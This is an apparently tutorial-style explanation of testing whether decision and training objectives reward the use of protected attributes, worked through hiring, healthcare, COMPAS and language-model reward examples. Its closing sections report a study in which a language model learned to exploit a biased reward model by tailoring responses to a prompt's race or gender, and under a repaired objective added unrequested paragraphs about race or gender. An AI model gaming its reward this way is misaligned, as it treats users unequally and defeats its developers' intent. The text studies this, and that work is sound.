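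Some differences between the objectives don't count towards *e*. An amount the agency receives whatever it decides raises both maxima equally, so it leaves the value of *S* unchanged. Doubling every payoff doubles the value but changes no decision, so the two objectives should be on the same scale before anyone compares them. Because the argument uses only expected payoffs, the payoffs for individual people may differ by more than *e* between the objectives, provided the differences average out to *e* or less under every policy.

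A measured value of exactly zero gives much less assurance. In the agency's example, *S* has no value at a cut-off of 0.40, because coaching the men only breaks even, so the objective passes the test. If the true cut-off is even slightly lower, *S* has value and the objective fails. At 0.39, for example, *S* is worth 0.005.

The repaired objective in the parental-leave example is fragile in the same way, because it passes only if two effects cancel exactly. People who take leave work 1,000 hours on average, but suppose the employer's records show 1,020. The adjusted objective then uses 1,290 expected hours for them and 1,310 for everyone else. With a hiring cost of 1,200 satisfied customers, an employer who knows both quality and leave status now rejects leave-takers whose quality is between about 0.916 and 0.930 customers an hour, while hiring other people of the same quality. The objective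 is no longer VoI-fair, but information about leave is worth at most about 5 customers per applicant, compared with about 138 at the same quality before the repair. An auditor who required exactly zero would reject an objective that has lost nearly all of the original incentive to use leave status, so it makes more sense to set a tolerance and check whether the value of the information is below it.

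### When a zero survives

Information has no value when one action is optimal at every posterior. For this to remain true despite errors in the objective, that action must also be clearly better than the alternatives. Suppose its expected payoff exceeds that of every other action by at least *m* at every posterior. An error of at most *e* can lower its payoff by up to *e* and raise another action's by up to *e*, which leaves a margin of at least *m* − 2*e*. If *e* is below *m*/2, the same action is therefore still best, and the value of *S* is still zero.

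With a cut-off of 0.50, the expected payoff from coaching is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 for a woman and −0.10 for a man. Not coaching has a payoff of zero, so it is best by at least 0.10 for everyone, and the value of *S* stays zero if each payoff is off by less than 0.05. If only the cut-off is in doubt, the agency can tolerate twice that error, because a lower cut-off raises the payoff from coaching but doesn't change the payoff from not coaching. The true cut-off would have to be below 0.40 for *S* to have value.

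The margin also covers errors that differ by sex. If the true objective included a bonus for coaching women, *S* would still have no value unless the bonus exceeded 0.20. A test using an objective that counted only the outcome would therefore give the right answer for any smaller bonus, even though that objective omits the bonus.

Each file needs its own margin, though the best action may differ from file to file. In a large population, some people will almost certainly have probabilities close to the cut-off, so the smallest margin will usually be near zero and the finding that *S* has zero value overall will not be robust. The agency can still report the share of jobseekers whose margin is more than 2*e*, for whom *S* has no value under any objective within the error.

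A zero can also be robust without a margin if *S* and *Y* are independent given the file. The agency could then be wrong about the cut-off by any amount and still get the right answer. Independence gives no such protection if the true objective depends directly on *S*, even slightly, whereas a margin protects against small errors of any sort, including that one.

Brier loss and log loss have no margin. When the probability is *p*, reporting *q* instead increases the expected Brier loss by (*q* − *p*)². A report that is wrong by 0.01 adds only 0.0001, and closer reports add even less. Under log loss, the increase also shrinks to zero as *q* approaches *p*. Even where *S* doesn't change the probability, a small direct dependence of the target on *S* gives *S* value. For example, suppose both sexes have a rate of 0.35, but the true target adds 0.01 for each man and subtracts 0.01 for each woman.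 The best reports are then 0.36 and 0.34, and *S* is worth 0.0001 under squared error. A system trained to minimise this loss would therefore do slightly better by finding a proxy for sex.

### Testing a range of cut-offs

An agency that cannot settle on one objective can test every objective it considers plausible. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* gives the example of doctors, who may penalise a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of tests is manageable because every other decision problem can be built from threshold problems.

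The employer who places recruits in office, general or field posts is an example. The employer's value function has two kinks. Its slope rises by 3, from −3 to 0, at a probability of 1/3, and by 2.5 at 4/5. The value of any information to this employer is therefore 3 times its value in a threshold problem with a cut-off of 1/3, plus 2.5 times its value in one with a cut-off of 4/5. For the aptitude test, these two values are 0.0667 and 0.02, and 3 × 0.0667 + 2.5 × 0.02 gives 0.25, which matches the earlier calculation.

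The V-shaped scoring rules in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, which can establish Blackwell's order, are threshold problems on a different scale. The score depends only on whether the reported probability is above or below a kink, and moving from below to above it changes the score by (*Y* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the position of the kink and is at most one half. This is the agency's payoff from coaching divided by 1 − *c*. (For kinks above one half, the divisor is *c*.)

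For the jobseekers with rates of 0.30 and 0.40, the value of *S* at different cut-offs traces out the triangle described earlier:

| Cut-off | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of *S* | 0 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |

The value of 0.0025 under the Brier loss therefore comes entirely from cut-offs between 0.30 and 0.40. If the agency is sure that the true cut-off lies between 0.45 and 0.60, none of the objectives it considers plausible rewards using *S*. The result also covers objectives with several levels of help, as long as every probability at which the agency would switch levels lies in that range. It also holds if the true cut-off differs between women and men, as long as both cut-offs are in that range.

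If the plausible range were 0.38 to 0.50, *S* could be worth anything from zero to 0.010, and the agency would have to report that uncertainty or find out more about its costs. Between 0.32 and 0.38, *S* is always worth at least 0.010, so the agency would know that its objective rewards using *S* without knowing the exact objective.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, recommend a similar check for judging whether an explanation of an AI's output could help people decide. When the payoffs are unclear, they evaluate the information over a grid of scoring rules and look at the worst case. But a grid can miss value that lies between its points. An auditor who tried cut-offs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on would find that *S* had no value at any of them, because the triangle fits exactly between 0.3 and 0.4. Choosing the cut-offs from the data is safer. The graph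 is made of straight lines and can peak only at a probability that the agency would assign to some file without knowing *S*, so the auditor can find the largest value by checking each of those probabilities within the range and the two ends of the range.

A single calculation can also test the whole range. Flores and colleagues propose a *clipped* Brier loss for a cut-off somewhere between *a* and *b*. This loss replaces any reported probability below *a* with *a* and any above *b* with *b* before squaring the error. The value of *S* under this loss is twice the area under the graph between *a* and *b*. Because the graph never goes below zero and has no jumps, the area is zero only if *S* has no value at any cut-off in the range. With a range of 0.45 to 0.60, clipping changes 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 to 0.45, so knowing *S* makes no difference. The value of *S* would still be zero if the men's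 rate rose to 0.45.

Choosing *a* and *b* takes judgement, but less than choosing a single cut-off. Flores and colleagues suggest asking at what probability the harm of intervening would outweigh any realistic benefit, and at what probability nobody would still demand more certainty before acting. They apply this to tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer, for which different authorities have recommended risk thresholds of 1.66, 2 and 3 per cent. They compared a standard prediction model with one adapted to the 2 per cent threshold. The adapted model's overall Brier loss was much worse, 0.0415 against 0.0263, but its average loss over thresholds from 1.66 to 3 per cent was lower, 0.000545 against 0.000662. A hospital that chose by overall loss would have picked the worse model for this decision, and testing *S* by overall Brier loss can mislead for the same reason.

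This method requires a yes-or-no outcome. With three or more possible outcomes, beliefs no longer lie along a line, and there is no equally short list of cut-offs to check.

### Options and decisions left out of the objective

If the written objective leaves out something too large for the 2*e* bound to help, we may still be able to tell whether the omission makes information more or less valuable. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) examines when every piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another, whatever the starting belief. This reverses Blackwell's question, which compares pieces of information across all decision problems. The condition holds exactly when the first problem's value function minus the second's is convex. The extra value of any information is then the average of this difference at the updated beliefs minus its value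 at the starting belief, which is never negative because the difference is convex.

Log loss and Brier loss satisfy the condition. The curvature of the value function is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) under log loss, which is at least 4, and 2 under Brier loss. Subtracting twice the Brier value function from the log-loss value function therefore leaves a convex function, so any information about a yes-or-no outcome is worth at least twice as much under log loss, measured in nats, as under Brier loss. In the agency's example, the two values are 0.0055 and 0.0025. A developer who measured the value of *S* with Brier loss could double it to get a lower bound on the value of *S* for a system trained on log loss.

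Adding an option to a decision can make some information less valuable. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor treats a hand that may have a sprain, a simple break or a displaced break, and can either do nothing or put on a cast. If the insurer also covers surgery, the doctor values all information at least as much as before, because surgery replaces only one of the existing options in some cases. If the insurer instead covers rehabilitation exercises, which replace each of the existing options in some cases, some information loses value. A doctor who was undecided between doing nothing and using a cast would have valued any news, but can now prescribe exercises, and small changes in the evidence wouldn't change that choice.

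The agency could run into the same problem. Suppose the cut-off is 0.50 and the agency has forgotten that it can also offer a short workshop, which has half the benefit of coaching and a cost of 0.20. The workshop is the best choice for probabilities between 0.40 and 0.60. Among people whose file implies rates of 0.45 for women and 0.55 for men, *S* is worth 0.025 if the only choice is whether to coach, but nothing if the workshop is available, since everyone should go to it. Omitting the workshop therefore produces a false alarm for this file. Among people with rates of 0.36 and 0.42, *S* is worth nothing without the workshop and 0.005 with it, because the agency would offer the workshop only to the men. For this file, the omission hides an incentive to use *S*.

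Adding an intensive course that was worth offering only at probabilities above 0.80, however, could never lower the value of *S*, because it would take cases only from ordinary coaching. Whitmeyer also finds that a change in the decision-maker's attitude to risk has no predictable effect. An auditor who knows only that a lender's written objective assumes the wrong degree of caution therefore cannot tell whether the measured value of race is too high or too low.

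De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, gives Whitmeyer's condition a simple interpretation. Information is always worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision, with the two payoffs added. The proof uses the fact that any convex function of beliefs is the value function of some decision problem. Let *V*′ be the value function of the first problem and *V* that of the second. When the condition holds, *V*′ − *V* is convex, so it is the value function of a third problem. Someone who faces the second and third problems together, and can choose freely in each, has the value function *V*′.

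A measured value can therefore be a lower bound. Suppose the agency tests only its decision about coaching, but also decides whom to telephone with details of vacancies. If neither decision limits the other and the total payoff is the sum of the two, the true value of *S* is its value for coaching plus its value for the calls. Its value for the calls cannot be negative, so with a cut-off of 0.35 for coaching, *S* is worth at least 0.025, even if the calls matter much more than the coaching.

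*S* can have no value for one decision and still have value for the objective as a whole. With a cut-off of 0.50, *S* has no value for coaching. But if a call is worth a tenth as much as coaching and has a cut-off of 0.35, *S* is worth 0.0025 for the calls, so the agency has a reason to find out people's sex. An auditor who wants to clear an objective therefore has to check every decision the system makes, while finding one separate decision for which *S* has value is enough to show an incentive.

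The lower bound fails if the decisions compete for the same budget or staff, or if the omitted part concerns the same decision. For example, the earlier bonus of 0.10 for coaching women reduced the value of *S* to zero at a cut-off of 0.35, so an auditor who had overlooked the bonus would have wrongly measured 0.025.

### When the target is wrong

So far the written objective has had roughly the right aim. A more serious error is to train a system on an outcome that is easy to record instead of the one that matters. The best-known case is a programme of extra care that used predicted medical costs to identify the sickest patients, and so understated the needs of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that correcting this would have raised the share of patients getting extra help who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

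An invented example shows how this affects the test. Suppose half the patients with a certain file are Black and half are White. Of the Black patients, 30 per cent will have high costs and 40 per cent have high need. Of the White patients, 40 per cent will have high costs and 30 per cent have high need. The hospital gains 1 from enrolling someone with the outcome it is looking for, and each place costs 0.35. Knowing race is worth 0.025 per patient under either measure, but the best policy is to enrol only the White patients when the outcome is high cost and only the Black patients when it is high need. Judged by need, the policy learned from costs has an expected payoff of −0.025 per patient, compared with zero for a policy that ignores race.

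The 2*e* bound does not help here. The expected payoff from enrolling only the White patients is 0.025 under one objective and −0.025 under the other, so *e* is at least 0.05, and the bound is at least four times the value being tested. A result of zero would be no more reliable. If both groups had the same rate of high costs, a test based on cost would give race a value of zero, even though knowing race would help the hospital find the patients in greatest need.

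Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, work out when an extra feature does harm in this way. Let *T* be the true outcome, and let *q*(*X*) and *q*(*X*,*S*) be the best predictions of the substitute outcome without and with *S*. The algebra in their proof leads to an exact expression for how much *S* increases the squared error in predicting *T*:

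$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}(q(X,S)\mid X)\big] \;-\; 2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(q(X,S),\,T\mid X)\big]$$

The first term measures how much *S* changes the predictions, and the second measures how far those changes follow the true outcome. If *S* is related to the substitute and to the true outcome in opposite directions, the second term adds to the error, so using *S* is certain to make predictions worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving a feature out in that case. But *S* can also make predictions worse when both relationships run in the same direction. For example, if two equally large groups have cost rates that differ by 10 percentage points, using *S* makes predictions of need worse unless their rates of need differ by more than 5 points in the same direction.

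More information still helps if the substitute differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features. Random errors in recording individual patients' needs are therefore less worrying than a small error that always favours the same group.

The main example is criminal justice, where courts want to predict crime but have records only of arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest, but is also more likely to be arrested in future. A model that uses the neighbourhood predicts arrests better but can predict crime worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this with records of 25,918 felony arrests in one American county, and had to simulate the true offences because nobody observes them. Whether adding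 the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime depended on how they assumed the two were related, so arrest data alone could not have settled the question.

Data on need do exist in the healthcare case. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs from a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs, race, sex and age. They checked how many enrolled patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it enrolled more Black patients. Because it dropped past costs and demographic details together, the comparison doesn't show how much harm came from race alone.

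Checking a model's accuracy on its own target would not reveal the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed an ordinary validity check, because hospitals record it reliably and it measures the use of care well. Giving the model the protected attribute does not fix the problem either. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts doctors' diagnoses of diabetes from age, BMI and race. Many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, and some groups see doctors less often. The model underestimated the true risk for every group, with the largest errors for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

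Changing the target can help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares how readily a model can learn from different racial groups' data. Among patients the model rated as high-risk, this measure differed significantly between Black and White patients when the target was cost, but not when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, significant differences remained whichever target the researchers used.

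The VoI-fairness test can detect a wrong target only if someone has already identified the right one. The cost objective can fail if the hospital lists need as the essential feature, because White patients tend to have higher costs than Black patients with the same need, but it passes if the hospital lists future cost instead. An auditor who suspects a wrong target could measure the true outcome for a random sample of patients. Even a sample too small to train a new model might show whether using race, or any other feature, helped find the people in need.

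### When the probabilities are uncertain

The agency may know exactly what it wants and still be unsure of the rates at which women and men find work. More records of jobseekers can reduce this uncertainty, and enough of them will reveal the rates. Collecting more of the same data doesn't fix a wrong target, such as using costs to measure need.

Small errors in the rates have about the same effect as small errors in the payoffs. If every estimated rate is within *d* of the true one, each policy's expected payoff is wrong by at most *d*, and the value of *S* by at most 2*d*. The margin condition also applies. With a cut-off of 0.50, the rates of 0.30 and 0.40 could each be wrong by almost 0.10 without giving *S* any value.

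Estimates from small samples tend to exaggerate the value of *S*. Suppose women and men with the same file both have a true rate of 0.35, and the agency has records of 100 people of each sex. The two sample rates will almost always differ by chance, so under the Brier loss *S* will appear to be worth about 0.0011 on average, nearly half its value when the true rates were 0.30 and 0.40. Guo and colleagues warn that with complicated inputs such as images, the same error can make the best performance a decision-maker could attain look perfect. They therefore estimate the probabilities from one part of the data and measure performance on another. On fresh records, using the agency's two sample rates instead of one pooled rate would increase the loss by about 0.0011 on average.

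Sometimes the evidence supports several sets of probabilities and gives no reason to prefer one. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, suggests calculating the value of information under each set and reporting the range. If the lowest value is above the auditor's tolerance, the objective rewards using protected attributes whichever set is right, and if the highest is below it, the objective passes the test.

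Checking only the extremes can miss cases where information has value. Suppose the cut-off is 0.50, and a recession could add anything from 0 to 20 percentage points to the rates of 0.30 and 0.40. If it adds nothing, both rates are below the cut-off. If it adds 20 points, the rates are 0.50 and 0.60, and neither is below it. *S* has no value in either case. But if the recession adds 15 points, the rates are 0.45 and 0.55, and *S* is worth 0.025. Iskandar proves that this can happen in general for partial information, such as a single attribute. Checking the extremes does find the highest value if the same action would be best without the information under all the plausible probabilities.

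Iskandar distinguishes this range from the value of information to someone who has a rule for acting under such uncertainty. One cautious rule chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff under the worst plausible probabilities. Suppose there are two actions and two states, the right action yields 1 and the wrong one −1, and nothing is known about the probabilities. Perfect information is worth between 0 and 1, depending on which probabilities are right. But under the cautious rule, the guaranteed expected payoff is −1 without the information, since either action might be wrong, and 1 with it, so the information is worth 2, which is outside the range. If the decision-maker may toss a coin between the actions, the guaranteed expected payoff without information rises to 0, and the information is worth 1.

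Caution can also make a protected attribute less valuable. Suppose the agency, with a cut-off of 0.35, knows that one sex has a rate of 0.30 and the other 0.40, but not which is which. *S* is worth 0.025 either way. But coaching only the men loses 0.025 if the women have the higher rate, and coaching only the women loses the same amount if the men do. The cautious agency therefore does best to treat everyone alike, and learning a jobseeker's sex is worth nothing to it. A model trained in the usual way instead acts on whichever rates it estimates from its data, so the range of values is a better guide to what it might gain from *S*.

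## Testing the losses and rewards used in training

The calculations so far assume known outcome rates, but a developer has only records. To test a training loss, the developer can fit one model on the essential features *F* and another on *F* and *S*, then compare their losses on records not used to fit either model. If knowing *S* lowers the loss, the objective rewards using it and is not VoI-fair relative to *F*.

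### Estimating the value from records

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose *F* and the loss before looking at any results.
2. Split the records at random into two parts.
3. On the first part, fit a model that uses *F* and a model that uses *F* and *S*, with the same method and settings.
4. For each person in the second part, subtract the loss of the model with *S* from the loss of the model without it.
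5. Average these differences to estimate the value of *S*, and give a confidence interval.

Fresh records in the second part guard against the exaggerated values that small samples produce.

The interval can be wide. Among the employment agency's jobseekers with rates of 0.30 and 0.40, *S* is worth 0.0025 under the Brier loss. If both models have learned the rates exactly, using sex lowers the loss by 0.0625 for a man who needs coaching and raises it by 0.0375 for a man who doesn't. Across all jobseekers, these differences have a standard deviation of about 0.047, so the standard error of their average is 0.047/√*n* for *n* people. A typical 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.0004 to 0.0054 with 1,000 people, and from about 0.0016 to 0.0034 with 10,000.

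An auditor with 1,000 records could therefore easily find no significant difference when the objective does reward using *S*. To clear an objective, the auditor should check that the whole interval lies below the chosen tolerance. Repeating the procedure with other random splits shows how much the result depends on the split, but the repetitions use the same people's records, so they are not independent samples.

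### Predicting reoffending

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this procedure to data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica published the records. The outcome is whether a person reoffended within two years, the protected attribute is race, and the objective is the negative Brier loss. The only essential feature is the charge degree (misdemeanour or felony). For simplicity, they keep only the two largest racial groups, labelled African-American and Caucasian in the data.

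They fitted the two models on half the records and tested them on the other half. The model given race had the lower loss, with a p-value of 0.003, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if race had no value. Among people with the same charge degree, this model predicted a higher risk for African-American defendants. The Brier loss therefore fails the test.

To repair the objective, they add a penalty on the scores of African-American defendants:

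$$-(D-Y)^2 \;-\; \lambda \cdot D \cdot 1[\text{African-American}]$$

Here *D* is the predicted risk, *Y* is 1 if the person reoffended, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. They choose *λ* to make the value of race, given the charge degree, as small as possible. Other researchers had already added fairness penalties to training losses, but they had to choose the size of the penalty themselves, whereas here the test determines it.

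The final models use age, sex, race, the number of prior offences, the charge degree and the COMPAS score. Jørgensen and colleagues included the COMPAS score despite the controversy about it, arguing that a model with a VoI-fair objective may use features that would look unfair by themselves. They used 60 per cent of the records to fit the models, 20 per cent to choose the penalty and 20 per cent to measure the results, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The table gives averages, with the smallest and largest results in brackets.

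| | Original objective | Repaired objective |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty *λ* | 0 | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) |
| Mean predicted risk, African-American | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.58) | 0.44 (0.40 to 0.48) |
| Mean predicted risk, Caucasian | 0.43 (0.40 to 0.44) | 0.43 (0.40 to 0.44) |
| Brier loss | 0.205 (0.197 to 0.213) | 0.215 (0.202 to 0.228) |

A model that gave everyone the same score would have a Brier loss of 0.250, so the repaired model still predicts better than that.

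We can work out what the penalty does to each score. If an African-American defendant will reoffend with probability *p*, the expected payoff from a score of *D* is −(*D* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) − *λD*. Its slope is −2(*D* − *p*) − *λ*, which is zero when

$$D \;=\; p - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The penalty therefore lowers the best score by half the penalty's size, or about 0.135 on average. The mean fell by slightly less, 0.12, perhaps partly because scores can't go below zero.

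The penalised objective is equivalent to squared error with a new target, *Y* − *λ*/2 for African-American defendants and *Y* for everyone else. At any charge degree, race loses its value when *λ*/2 equals the difference between the two groups' reoffending rates. A penalty of 0.27 implies a difference of about 13.5 percentage points. If the difference is the same for misdemeanours and felonies, race was worth at most a quarter of 0.135², or about 0.0046, before the repair. The p-value shows that the value of race was probably above zero but does not measure its size. If the difference varies by charge degree, no single penalty can bring the value of race exactly to zero for both misdemeanours and felonies.

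The repaired scores are no longer calibrated. If an African-American and a Caucasian defendant both score 0.40, their chances of reoffending are about 0.535 and 0.40, respectively. A court that detained everyone with a score above 0.50 would in effect detain African-American defendants only if their risk was above 0.635. This could be appropriate if the records overstate reoffending among African-American defendants, as arrest records may. But the size of the penalty is based on the gap in the records, and the calculation does not estimate how much of that gap is error.

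The result also depends on leaving prior offences out of *F*. The model's inputs include the number of prior offences, but the test compares everyone with the same charge degree, whatever their record. Two defendants with the same charge degree, record and true risk therefore receive scores 0.135 apart if one is African-American and the other Caucasian. Many people would consider a criminal record at least as legitimate a basis for predicting reoffending as the charge degree. If *F* included prior offences, the penalty would reflect only the gap among people with the same charge degree and record, which could be much smaller.

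### When the model differs from the objective

The test concerns the best policy under an objective, but training may not find that policy. Ashurst and colleagues warn that a trained model can be far from optimal if it is too simple or has too little data. In that case, a correct result about the objective may not hold for the model.

A simple model may be unable to use *S* even when the objective rewards doing so. In the earlier example of two coins, where *Y* is 1 exactly when *X* and *S* differ, a model that can only add separate effects of *X* and *S* would predict 1/2 every time. The held-out comparison would then give *S* a value of zero instead of 1/4.

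Restricting a model to a simple form can also create an incentive to use *S* when the objective gives *S* no value. Suppose 60 per cent of young and old jobseekers need coaching but only 20 per cent of middle-aged ones do, regardless of sex. Half the jobseekers are men. Of the men, 40 per cent are young, 40 per cent old and 20 per cent middle-aged. Of the women, 10 per cent are young, 10 per cent old and 80 per cent middle-aged. A model with a separate rate for each age group gains nothing from using sex. But if the model has to fit a straight line through the three age groups, the line is flat and the model predicts 0.40 for everyone. Adding sex lets it predict 0.52 for men and 0.28 for women, which lowers the Brier loss by 0.0144.

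A developer can therefore learn from running the comparison twice, once with a flexible model and plenty of data, and once with the type of model they intend to use. The first run gives the better estimate of what the objective rewards, while the second shows what training is likely to reward in practice. Neither establishes what the finished model does, because training may stop before the model picks up a useful pattern, or may leave in place a pattern from an earlier stage that the current objective doesn't reward. The developer also has to examine the finished model's outputs, for example by changing the protected attribute in an input and leaving everything else the same.

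### Gaps that predictions add to fair outcomes

Even an optimal model's predictions can differ more between two groups than the recorded outcomes do. Ashurst and colleagues measure this excess as the size of the gap between the groups' average predictions minus the size of the gap between their average outcomes. In their earlier hiring-test example, zero-one loss produces a large excess and squared error produces none.

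Their example of a music course shows that a model can introduce a gap between the sexes even when the outcomes have none. Half of the women and half of the men have high musical aptitude. In both sexes, 95 per cent of people with high aptitude and 5 per cent of the rest pass the final test, so 50 per cent of each sex pass overall. The model predicts each person's final result from an initial test that is biased against women. All the men with high aptitude pass the initial test, but only 90 per cent of the women with high aptitude do. Among people with low aptitude, 5 per cent of each sex pass it.

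Under squared error, a model that doesn't know a student's sex predicts a 0.905 chance of passing the final test for students who passed the initial one and a 0.095 chance for those who failed it. More men pass the initial test, so the average prediction is 0.04 higher for men. Under zero-one loss, the model predicts that everyone who passed the initial test will pass the final one, and the gap between men's and women's average predictions is 0.05.

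If the model also knows each student's sex, the gap under squared error disappears, and both sexes have an average prediction of 0.50. The predictions are 0.907 for men who passed the initial test and 0.05 for men who failed it, and 0.903 and 0.136 for women. (The paper's table has 0.01 for men who failed, but the probabilities in the example imply 0.05.) The change helps women who failed the test but slightly lowers the prediction for women who passed, and Ashurst and colleagues note that able women who passed may think this unfair.

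This works for any loss under which the best prediction is the expected outcome, including squared error and log loss. If the model sees *S*, it predicts *E*[*Y* | *X*, *S*], so its average prediction for each group equals the group's average outcome. The same is true if the model doesn't see *S* but *S* would add nothing to its other inputs. These losses can therefore add a gap in average predictions only if *S* would be valuable to the model and the developer has withheld it.

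The guarantee no longer holds once the employer applies a cut-off. If an employer trains a model with squared error and then accepts everyone with a score above 0.50, the decisions are the same as under zero-one loss, and the gap can return. Accepting each person with a probability equal to their score would preserve the averages, but few employers would want to hire at random.

Ashurst and colleagues tested how often such gaps occur by generating 1,000 random six-variable problems for each type of loss, all with graphs that allowed an added gap. The best predictions added a gap of more than 0.01 in 20 per cent of the problems with zero-one loss and in 16 per cent of those with a loss such as squared error. Real problems are not random, so these figures show only that the gaps don't require very unusual conditions.

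If the recorded outcomes are unfair, an overall comparison can miss an added effect. In another of their examples, reviewers think maths and statistics degrees are equally valuable and start every applicant at 5 points, but add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. Men hold 80 per cent of the maths degrees and women 80 per cent of the statistics degrees. A model that imitates the reviewers but sees only the degree gives 5.6 to maths and 4.4 to statistics. The average gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but the model penalises everyone with a statistics degree, including the men, because of the reviewers' prejudice against women.

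### When the reward is itself a model

Developers of language models want helpful responses, and no existing record says how helpful a response is. They therefore ask people to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and train a *reward model* to reproduce the choices. The reward model gives each response a score *r*. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

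$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Further training then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores. The objective is now the output of a neural network that only approximates people's preferences. An auditor should therefore test the scores themselves, even if the people who made the comparisons never wanted the model to treat groups differently.

In this setting *S* is the group that a prompt gives for the user or for the person it asks about, and the action is the response. For two prompts that differ only in *S*, the value of *S* is the average of the best score under each prompt, minus the best average score that a single response can get under both:

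$$E_S\Big[\max_y r(S,y)\Big] \;-\; \max_y E_S\big[r(S,y)\big]$$

A reward model's scores can depend on *S* even when knowing *S* has no value under that model. Suppose half the users are women, and the model scores three responses to a question about saving money, one general and two written for a particular sex.

| Response | Shift only: woman | Shift only: man | Shift and bonus: woman | Shift and bonus: man |
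|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Written for women | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Written for men | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

In the "shift only" columns, every response scores 0.2 more if the user is a man. This is a *shift*, an amount the language model receives whatever it does. The general response is still best for both sexes, so *S* has no value. In the "shift and bonus" columns, a response written for the user's sex also gets a *bonus* of 0.3. A language model that knows the user's sex can average 5.3 by tailoring its responses, while the best single response averages 5.15. *S* is therefore worth 0.15, all of which comes from the bonus.

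Adding a constant to every score also has no effect if training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model. The best policy then multiplies each response's original probability by *e* to the power *r*/*β* and rescales the results to sum to one, where *r* is the response's score and *β* is the weight of the penalty. The constant cancels out in the rescaling, but a bonus of *b* for tailored responses multiplies their odds by *e* to the power *b*/*β*. With *β* = 0.1, a bonus of 0.09 makes the odds about 2.5 times as high. The penalty makes the language model a flexible decision-maker, so even a small bonus changes its behaviour.

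A shift can still do harm if a developer uses the scores in another way. For example, discarding every training example below a fixed score would remove more of one group's examples.

### Changing the group in a prompt

The most direct evidence of a bonus comes from *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, published in October 2026. Demir, Shen and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. They used 1,737 pairs for which the group should make no difference to the response, such as requests for cooking instructions.

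They first trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 10,000 prompts whose conversations never referred to a person, to limit any existing bias. They then sampled 16 responses to each prompt and used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score each response twice, once under its original prompt and once under the prompt with the other group. They kept only responses without words such as "she" or "Black" that would need changing to fit the other prompt, so both scores were for the same text.

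| Extra score under the white or male prompt | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all responses | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Responses written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Responses written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |
| Share of comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |

The reward model gave the same text a higher score if the prompt named a white or male person. The increase was larger for responses that the language model had written for that prompt. The increase averages about 0.24 for race and 0.23 for gender across the second and third rows. Half the difference between those rows is the bonus a response gets when the reward model scores it with the prompt it was written for, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender.

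From the same figures, we can calculate that the language model already earned about 0.045 more per response for race and 0.073 more for gender than it would have by giving both groups the same mix of its responses. These gains are small compared with the average change in an individual response's score when the prompt changed, which was 0.51 for race and 0.44 for gender. Leaving out responses with words like "she" may have removed some of the most obviously tailored ones.

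Demir and colleagues then trained the language model with a common method called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts their average score and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes the shift but not the bonus. After 1,000 steps, the language model's responses scored higher on prompts that didn't mention a person, but all four ratings of how evenly it treated the groups fell, including those for tone and for the substance of its advice. Of the training methods in the study, ordinary GRPO also produced the largest gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions about people and the lowest accuracy on questions where equal treatment was correct.

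To check whether the language model was getting the bonus, they compared the responses it wrote for each group, after swapping any words that named the group. They scored both sets under the same prompt, so that any shift cancelled out. The scores were almost the same before training, but afterwards the responses written for the group in the prompt scored higher. Training had therefore led the language model to tailor its responses to the group in ways that raised the reward model's scores.

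Every training prompt in this experiment named a race or a gender, so the language model had far more opportunity to learn the pattern than in ordinary training, where most prompts name neither. The study also used only one small language model and one reward model. Three other language models supplied the ratings. Their agreement was only fair after allowing for chance, though averaging over many responses reduces the noise.

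Demir and colleagues also tried to remove the incentive. One method scores each response under both prompts, after swapping any words that name the group, and averages the scores. A response that contains no such words then has the same score whichever group the prompt names, so *S* has no value in choosing among such responses. The method reduced stereotypes and differences in tone, but the language model added whole paragraphs of unrequested comments about race or gender, perhaps because these scored well under both prompts. Despite the repaired objective, the model also treated the groups less evenly as training went on.

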